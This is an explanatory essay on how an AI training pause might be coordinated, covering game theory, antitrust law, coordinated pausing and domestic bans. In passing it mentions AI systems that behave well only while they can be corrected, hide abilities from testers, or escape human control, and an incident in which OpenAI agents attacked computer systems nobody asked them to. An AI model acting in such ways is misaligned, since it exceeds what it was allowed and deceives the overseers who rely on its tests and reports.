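# Strategies for coordinating a pause in AI development: early bans, a single international project, and preparing to oppose a race

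## What an AI pause is, and three ways to bring one about

An AI pause is a halt to the training of AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Most people who want one fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, and they want time for safety research and law to catch up. Opponents argue that a pause would sacrifice large benefits, or would give the lead to whichever country or company ignored it. Most people on both sides accept that a developer who stops alone loses ground to those who continue. A pause is therefore a coordination problem, because someone has to get competing companies, and the competing states behind them, to stop together. Advocates disagree about how and when to do that.

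### How companies train a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Those discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Computers run text through the network, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the parameters slightly after each error. After trillions of words, the network can write, program and work through problems. This stage, called pretraining, is the slowest and most expensive part of the process, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks. Developers don't program these abilities by hand,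 and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators like the measure because they can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time before the model exists. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a top AI chip of 2023, would need more than three hundred years to reach that limit. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and in practice several weeks, because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, the hardware alone costs hundreds of millions. Frontier developers have long since moved on to larger runs. Few companies can raise that kind of money. UA.News reports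 that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

This concentration makes a pause imaginable, because a government would have only a few companies to watch. But the concentration may not last. PauseAI itself expects that better chips and training methods will some day let people train dangerous models for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home computers.

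### Why some researchers fear losing control

The fear is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Researchers call the problem of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend alignment, and developers judge their success at it largely by how the model behaves. But a capable system with other aims might behave well while its developers could still correct it. If that can happen, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of safety.

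Speed makes this worse. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, so each generation arrives sooner than the last did. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

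These people know the technology and most have a financial stake in it, so their worry is hard to attribute to ignorance, but it is still a forecast. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) himself argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that the right choices could make it very small.

### Pause, ban, pacing and conditional pause

People who argue about "pausing AI" often have different policies in mind. PauseAI proposes a full pause, which would stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, until developers could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an international agency would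 approve large training runs. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, would remain legal. The pause would have no end date, and PauseAI accepts that it should be permanent if alignment proves unsolvable. Companies now sell models far more powerful than GPT-4, so the proposal, read literally, would forbid training some new models that are weaker than those already in use.

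A permanent ban forbids a kind of system for good. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence in this way in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is easier to meet than beating humans at essentially everything, and some people would say that current models are close to meeting it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development in general until a new federal regulator had its rules in place.

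Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work keeps up. Amodei says his version "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies to confirm that they have. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing differently, as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. Under that definition, a long enough delay is hard to tell from a pause.

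The difference matters a great deal to people who want a full stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as offering to slow to 50, but after reading the second essay he decided that 85 was more accurate. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell where the edge is, but Amodei thinks researchers can learn a lot about that by studying current models, and that an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the danger.

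Under a conditional pause, development continues until a stated event or finding triggers a halt. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, urged every country to pass a law at once that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. Companies have also made conditional promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Three years later, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted that pledge back at the company in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The strength of such a promise depends on who decides whether the condition has been met, which in a voluntary pledge is the company itself.

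### The open letter of 2023

Pausing became a public cause in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The laboratories did not stop training these systems, and no government required them to.

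The letter did start an argument about what a useful pause would look like. That autumn, a group of forecasters and researchers debated the question online, and the blogger Scott Alexander sorted their positions in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month halt. Alexander thinks this is because the letter was a compromise, which people signed to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it.

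He calls the letter's request a simple pause, and the case against it is fairly strong. Companies probably needed six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, creating a compute overhang, which is computing capacity built up during a pause that would allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Such a jump would deny researchers the chance that gradual progress gives them to find faults in weaker systems first. The companies most worried about safety would also be the most likely to comply, so the others would gain on them. The benefit of a pause would be extra time for alignment research, but Amodei doubts that the time would have been worth much in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent.

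A surgical pause is timed to make each month of pausing more useful. Its supporters would wait until just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and then stop for slightly less time than the nearest rival needs to catch up. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause would last a little under two years. One leading company could in principle do this alone, by giving up most of its own lead. Alexander admits that the plan depends on how near the danger is and how long the lead is, and that nobody may know either.

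Under a regulatory pause, development stops until governments have built an agency that can examine new models and reject the dangerous ones. Manheim favoured something like this. Alexander expects such an agency to be far too cautious, as he thinks regulators of nuclear power and new medicines have been, but he finds that tolerable if the alternative is a real chance of catastrophe. The agency would not help much against an AI clever enough to fool its examiners, and people who expect that kind of AI tend to want what Alexander calls a total stop.

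Those who want no pause are at the other end of Alexander's list. Nora Belrose argued in the debate that researchers would move to countries without a pause, that illegal laboratories would be less careful than legal ones, and that the fight over when to resume would become partisan. She also thought alignment was going well, because companies had readily taught language models to behave. Others replied that a deceptive system would look the same, and the two sides did not resolve the disagreement. Alexander took a position between the camps and wanted pauses to be short and well chosen. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought a century without AI would more likely than not end in catastrophe or severe decline.

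### Three strategies for stopping together

One way to bring about a pause is to adopt limits or bans early, before dangerous systems exist and before a race is well under way. A race here means competition in which each developer or state speeds up because it expects the others to. Lawmakers might set a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the training compute that any one model may use, or they might forbid particular capabilities. One government can start alone, and an American law would apply to most of the leading companies. It would not apply to companies abroad, so a lasting ban needs a treaty among several governments, including the United States and China. The main difficulty is that legislators would have to forgo a profitable technology because of harms that have not happened yet.

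Another way to bring about a pause is to replace the race with a single project, called an exclusive project. Several governments would set up an international body with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and each would forbid such work everywhere else on its territory. Companies would not need to consent, but they would have to hand over or abandon their most valuable research. The pause would apply to everyone outside the project, while scientists inside it continued to build and study advanced models. This partly answers the objection that alignment research needs such models. States would have to do more than under a ban, because they would have to share the technology as well as give up developing it on their own. The plan also worries people like Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate summarised on Astral Codex Ten, who considers concentrated power the greatest danger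 from AI.

The remaining strategy assumes that neither an early ban nor a single international project will come in time. Its supporters would build organisations, public backing, draft laws and monitoring methods now, and use them once the race has become visible and events have made more people willing to act. This preparation doesn't require anyone in power to agree, but a halt would need the agreement of at least one government, and of several if it is to last. Holly Elmore was already doing this kind of work in 2023, when she urged advocates to take their case to the public and led a protest at Meta's office in San Francisco. *Pacing the Frontier* proposes something milder than opposition, but it also seeks to have the means ready in advance. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The main risk of this strategy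 is that too little time will remain between the public's first alarm and the point at which stopping no longer helps.

A campaigner could pursue all three strategies at once, and some of the work overlaps. For example, any of the three would benefit from inspectors who can tell where the large stocks of AI chips are and what their owners use them for.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any government has halted frontier training. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Congress was divided and inactive, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The administration has instead relied on an accord with the companies. On 3 December, its officials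 met six signatories, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The companies have gone somewhat further on their own. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's delay is about the closest anyone has come to Alexander's surgical pause, though it is very short and the company's smaller research continues. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders used *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new threshold of capability. The same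 day, Amodei asked for laws to slow the frontier but described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar responded that night that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

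## Why no company or country wants to stop alone

In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that stopping alone would only change who was in front. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why the 2023 open letter failed, which is that no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two models that might fit this situation, and they differ in how much trust can achieve.

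### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to hold back is worth little unless somebody can punish whoever breaks it. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Each side races only because it fears the other will, so good evidence of the other's restraint is enough to stop it.

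Which model fits AI depends a lot on how dangerous the players think racing is. In an example with invented numbers, two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it −10. If both hold back, each gets 3 from slower and safer progress. If either races, a catastrophe worth −100 to each country occurs with probability r. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the wins and losses cancel out on average, leaving only the risk of catastrophe.

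Suppose B holds back. If A also holds back, it gets 3. If A races, it gets 10 with probability 1 − r and −100 with probability r, for an average of 10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r. Racing is worse for A when 10 − 110r is less than 3, which happens when r is above about 6.4%.

| What the countries do | A's average payoff at r = 2% | A's average payoff at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
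| A races, B holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
| A holds back, B races | −11.8 | −19 |
| Both race | −2 | −10 |

At a 2% risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 7.8 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −11.8 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get −2 when they could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, the game becomes an assurance game. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and −1 by racing, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same out of self-interest. But a government that expects its rival to race will still race, even if it fears the risk, because it gets −10 instead of −19. The danger is there anyway, and racing gives it a chance of winning.

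At r = 10%, A gains 4 by holding back if B also holds back, but loses 9 if B races. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is at least 69% likely to do so. At r = 20%, a likelihood of about 35% is enough.

These results assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes similar games and finds a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither, depending on how large the risk is and whether each racer adds to it. If each racer in the example added its own 10% risk, A would get −20 by joining B's race and −19 by staying out, so it would stay out even if B raced. Risks probably add up if accidents come from each developer's own carelessness. They add up much less if the same unsolved alignment problem would cause every developer to fail.

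A race also lasts for years, and players can see who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game of many rounds, in which unsafe development has the higher payoff in each round. Two players who are always safe finish with an average of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe would finish with 68 each if nothing went wrong. But the risk of losing everything grows as unsafe players continue, and once it exceeds about 13%, both would have done better to be safe, even though unsafe development still has the higher payoff in each round. In the experiment, falling behind drove unsafe choices. A stylised game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that the leader's caution won't calm a follower who sees itself losing.

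### The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

People who want the United States to race usually reason as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma: China will build superintelligence if it can, so America must build it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind this view for the sake of argument and draw the opposite conclusion. Their argument runs as follows:

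1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match gradual gains, and it requires AI that can defeat a nuclear deterrent.
2. States are rational, understand all this, and care above all about their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. If it could steal the research, it would keep pace. If it couldn't, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded.
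4. America might lose control of the system. Only very rapid improvement would produce a decisive advantage, and rapid improvement leaves the least time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's.
5. Even if America kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A fast and secret project would give the public and its representatives little chance to restrain them.
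6. Each state would therefore prefer joint restraint to a race, even a race it expected to win. That makes it an assurance game, and the states can avoid the race if they can check on each other.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country might race without a serious risk of war. First, its rivals might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then they wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to beat them. Second, the country might hide the project, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. Third, its rivals might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

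The argument's main strength is that it relies on assumptions that advocates of racing need themselves and so can't easily reject. But it applies only to people who hold those assumptions. A government that wants better AI for its economy and ordinary military needs can race without believing in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that in 2024 most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, not superintelligence in particular.

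Katzke and Futerman also give too little support for their conclusion that both sides prefer restraint. They think a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or tyranny is enough. But in the worked example, a 2% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly negligible, still leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

The paper's assumption about survival creates a further difficulty, because it treats being at a rival's mercy as equal to the worst possible outcome. If losing the race counts as a loss of 100 in the example, the same as the catastrophe, then at r = 10% a country must be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so too. The paper describes such a case. America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, so America goes ahead.

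Katzke and Futerman reply that joint restraint is so much better than a race that it could work with far from perfect verification. In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint gives each side 10, a lone racer gets 2, mutual racing gives each side 1, and a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With those numbers, a side would do better to hold back if it were more than about 11% confident that the other would too. The required level of trust therefore ranges from 11% to 93%, depending on payoffs that nobody has measured. Their argument does show that a race to superintelligence isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

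### Do leaders believe the risk, and can they see restraint?

Choices in these games depend on the risk as leaders see it. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A government that believes this puts r near zero, so the risk gives it no reason to hold back, however well it can monitor China. Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as a response to Chinese competition, and *China Daily* compared the proposed agreement to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list.

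That suspicion has some basis. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to block shipments of AI chips to China so that American companies keep their lead and can be careful. This would help American companies trust one another to slow down, but it would give China no reason to do the same. Public statements don't always reflect what leaders believe, and a leader who expects to bargain may hide how worried he is.

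Superintelligence also might not decide a war between nuclear powers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that it would not. An attacker would have to disable an enemy's nuclear forces at the first attempt, with a plan it had never been able to test. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race would still be safe from invasion. That would remove much of the reason to race, but also much of the reason to bomb a rival's data centre, one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman's argument relies on.

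Leaders could get this wrong, and that states are rational and well informed is a strong assumption. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe. A leader who mistakenly fears a disarming strike might still attack first.

Restraint is also hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are often technically identical and spread throughout an economy. An inspector who learned enough to confirm compliance would also learn military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence, because training it would take the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy yet depends on it. But the companies closest to superintelligence sell the models they build along the way, so an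 inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary commercial one. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks an agreement between the two countries can work without perfect verification if cheating is easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each country does better by complying. She proposes that both governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in AI research done by AI itself, and on which work must slow or stop when those signs appear. This requires less trust than an immediate halt because neither side gives anything up until both have seen the same evidence, though each must still let the other see that evidence.

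Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before advanced AI arrives, when states may misjudge what their rivals have. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. A pause would lengthen that period, although inspections would reduce the uncertainty that worries her. Miles Brundage disagrees with her about speed. He thinks competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but competitors in a close race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

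### How awareness of AI's power could start a race

Some advocates of slowing AI down think that as officials come to understand it better, things may get worse before they improve, and they call the dangerous stage a "valley of doom". Campaigners often assume instead that officials who understand AI better will want to slow it down. A government that pays little attention to advanced AI might still restrict it because voters worry about their jobs, and one that fully understands the technology might conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet. In between is a government that understands how powerful superintelligence would be but sees China, rather than the AI, as the threat. Once officials treat the subject as a matter of national survival, they pay little attention to arguments for restraint.

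Suppose officials in the worked example learn that the stakes are five times larger than they thought, so that winning is worth 50 and losing −50, but don't change their estimate of the danger. Racing against a country that holds back is now the better choice as long as the risk r is below about 31%, up from 6.4%. A government that thought the risk was 10% would have held back before if it trusted its rival to do the same, but now it would race.

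There are some signs of this pattern. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 report in which a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop human-level AI first, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. InfoCom reports that Trump, who dismisses the danger of catastrophe, also argues for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. But the claim is hard to test, because "awareness" combines several beliefs: that superintelligence is possible, that it is urgent, that it would decide wars, and that the main threat comes from a particular place. A government might come to hold these beliefs in any order. It seems more reasonable for campaigners to explain the danger along with the power than to keep officials uninformed.

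The same advocates distinguish three pathways by which governments might slow AI:

- **General worries.** Governments don't yet treat AI as a matter of national survival, and the public pushes for restrictions because of jobs, children's safety or deepfakes. Fears that fell well short of extinction also slowed nuclear power, and genetically modified crops in Europe. The weakness is that such a coalition might restrict the products companies sell and ignore the more powerful models they use internally.
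- **Existential risk.** Fear of AI itself outweighs rivalry with China. A modest version needs little awareness, as when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, while an ambitious one, such as a treaty with China, probably needs a great deal.
- **National security.** Strategic reasoning happens to favour slowing, either for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give or because rivals would sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence. This pathway is fragile. Officials who believe that their own data centres are safe from attack, or that China has a hidden one, would draw the opposite conclusion.

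These pathways only partly match the strategies of an early ban, an exclusive project and preparation to oppose a race, because they concern why a government might act rather than what it would do and when. General worries could lead one country to set an early limit, and fear of extinction could lead to a treaty. Both concerns could also supply the support that opponents of a race hope to have ready. National security reasoning could lead to a treaty or perhaps to an exclusive project, but none of the pathways requires such a project.

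### Coordinated pausing among companies

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale, and they might solve it by agreeing in advance to stop together. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme. First, developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and withholds related research. The other participants, once warned, also stop work on similar models. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

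The scheme lets each company hold back on condition that the others do, and it gives everyone fresh evidence of danger when they have to decide. This might turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But rivals also learn from a failed test that a powerful and perhaps valuable capability is within reach, and some of them may speed up. Alaga and Schuett admit that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, but they cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought that laboratories should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts can easily agree on this while nobody has defined "sufficiently", and Alaga and Schuett don't set the thresholds or specify which models count as similar.

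Companies could also abuse the tests. A leader might falsely report a failure to freeze its rivals, and a follower might welcome a pause to catch up. Perhaps more often, a developer would train its models to pass the tests without making the models safe. Alaga and Schuett suggest open procedures and whistleblower protection to guard against false alarms, and secret test questions to prevent cheating.

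Free riders are a bigger problem, because a company that stays out can keep training and selling while the others pause. Alaga and Schuett accept that a single such company might be enough to cause severe harm. Amodei now says much the same about voluntary commitments in general, according to InfoCom. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought Chinese companies were unlikely to gain much, because the pauses would be short and American export controls limited their supply of chips. They also thought fear of the Communist Party discouraged these companies from building large language models, a reason that is less convincing now.

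Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in how firmly they bind a company. Felstead has since examined how American antitrust law, which protects competition, would apply to them. The versions that rely on private contracts bind companies more firmly than goodwill does, but they also carry the legal risk:

| Version | What makes a company stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
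| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | High, because competitors agree to limit output |
| Shared auditor | Each company's contract with the same auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still halts its rivals |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | Largely absent, because companies are obeying a law |

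Alaga and Schuett prefer the shared auditor in the near term but think governments should eventually require pauses by law. Under a private contract, a company with a very profitable model could pay the penalty and carry on.

### Whether antitrust law forbids a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause is, at least in form, an agreement to produce less. Felstead doubts that a safety justification would make a pause lawful. The Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public. Felstead adds that the promises,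 warnings, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay six days earlier. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down on its own. Publicly endorsing an essay is far less than signing a detailed contract, but it was enough to draw a lawsuit. Legal risk also makes company lawyers reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, even about security, according to Just Security.

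*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called it a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Clubic also describes a case that supports some suspicion. European carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars.

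Other lawyers think that the companies exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. Jonathan Kanter, the division's former head, says in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because it was never illegal. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. They are probably right about sharing test methods or warnings of attacks, but an agreement on when to stop training is harder to defend. The 2014 official statement that permits companies to share information about cyberattacks doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns technical threats, not the pace of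 development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in the existing statutory safe harbours.

New guidance could reduce the uncertainty. The previous administration withdrew the old guidelines on cooperation between competitors (Perlman, *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, 2026), and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) invited comments on new ones until 21 May. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was clear enough.

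Even a full antitrust exemption would only let companies agree to pause. It wouldn't make any of them join, or stop one from leaving once its rivals had paused. A law requiring every developer in the country to stop at the same threshold would deal with both the antitrust problem and domestic free riders. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, and the least likely in the near term.

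## Banning or limiting dangerous AI in one country before it is built

A legislature can bind every AI developer in its country without any foreign government's consent. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for slowing AI, countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. But in later work on pacing, the project's forecasters say it may be good to start with domestic rules.

One argument for acting early is that a ban meets less political opposition when nobody sells the product yet, because it has no customers or revenue and few employees to defend it. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001 by making it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. Nobody was known to have cloned a person, so there was no cloning industry to object. A late law may also achieve less, because the regulator has to take a working model away from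 businesses that depend on it, and anyone who has copied the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) can keep running it. Another reason to start early is that legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow, talking tree.

The most serious reason to act early is that people may not be able to recover from a mistake. Aviation rules improved because investigators learned from each crash. But if people permanently lost control in the first big failure of a superintelligence, they could not improve the rules afterward.

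The political argument for an early ban was stronger a few years ago. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out in Common Dreams that Anthropic is now a trillion-dollar company. Investors have paid for growth that a ban would prevent. A limit set somewhat above today's best models would at least let companies keep selling their current products. The argument about second chances is also weaker if smaller failures come first, because lawmakers who wait for them will have a better idea of what to forbid.

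### What could trigger the law

Any limit needs a trigger, meaning a fact that officials can establish and that brings the rule into force. The main candidates fail in different ways:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest training runs, before they start | Strong models trained with less compute; abilities added later | Legislators set the number, and developers report their totals |
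| Measured capability | Dangerous abilities, however a model got them | Abilities that testers don't look for or that a model hides | Whoever writes and runs the tests |
| Forbidden activity | A route to danger, such as AI building its successor | Other routes; work hidden inside a company | Prosecutors and courts, usually afterwards |
| Licence | Any model the licensing agency judges unsafe | Dangers the examiners can't recognise | The agency |
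| Data-centre limit | Growth in computing capacity | Training in data centres that already exist | Officials who inspect and permit buildings |

A compute limit can apply before a model exists, but a fixed limit goes out of date. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, after two years a developer could stay under the limit and still train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and from the computing power used to run it. An agency could keep revising the limit, but they expect that to be difficult.

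One proposal is to regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, much as American agencies supervise banks and insurers. The rules would cover anything these companies build, by any method. They would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, though nobody has shown that such a method exists.

Capability tests directly measure the abilities people worry about, but they can only be run on a model that already exists. By the time a model fails a test, someone could steal it. Tests could therefore prevent a model's release more easily than they could prevent it from being built.

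Banning an activity avoids both problems if the activity is easy to recognise, but recursive self-improvement is hard to recognise. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so a ban on AI helping to build AI would halt ordinary work at the company. A ban on improvement with no human involved would be too weak, because a company could comply by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

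### The data-centre moratorium

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he wrote with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Converge Digest, *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*). It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

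A 20-megawatt site is small by industry standards. It can run about 14,000 top chips from 2023, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of networking and cooling. At full speed, they would perform 10^25 operations, PauseAI's proposed limit for a whole training run, in just over eight days.

The bill would hold down the size of future training runs, and the effect would grow each year the moratorium lasted. It would still allow companies to train models in existing data centres, and they could even move computing power from serving customers to training.

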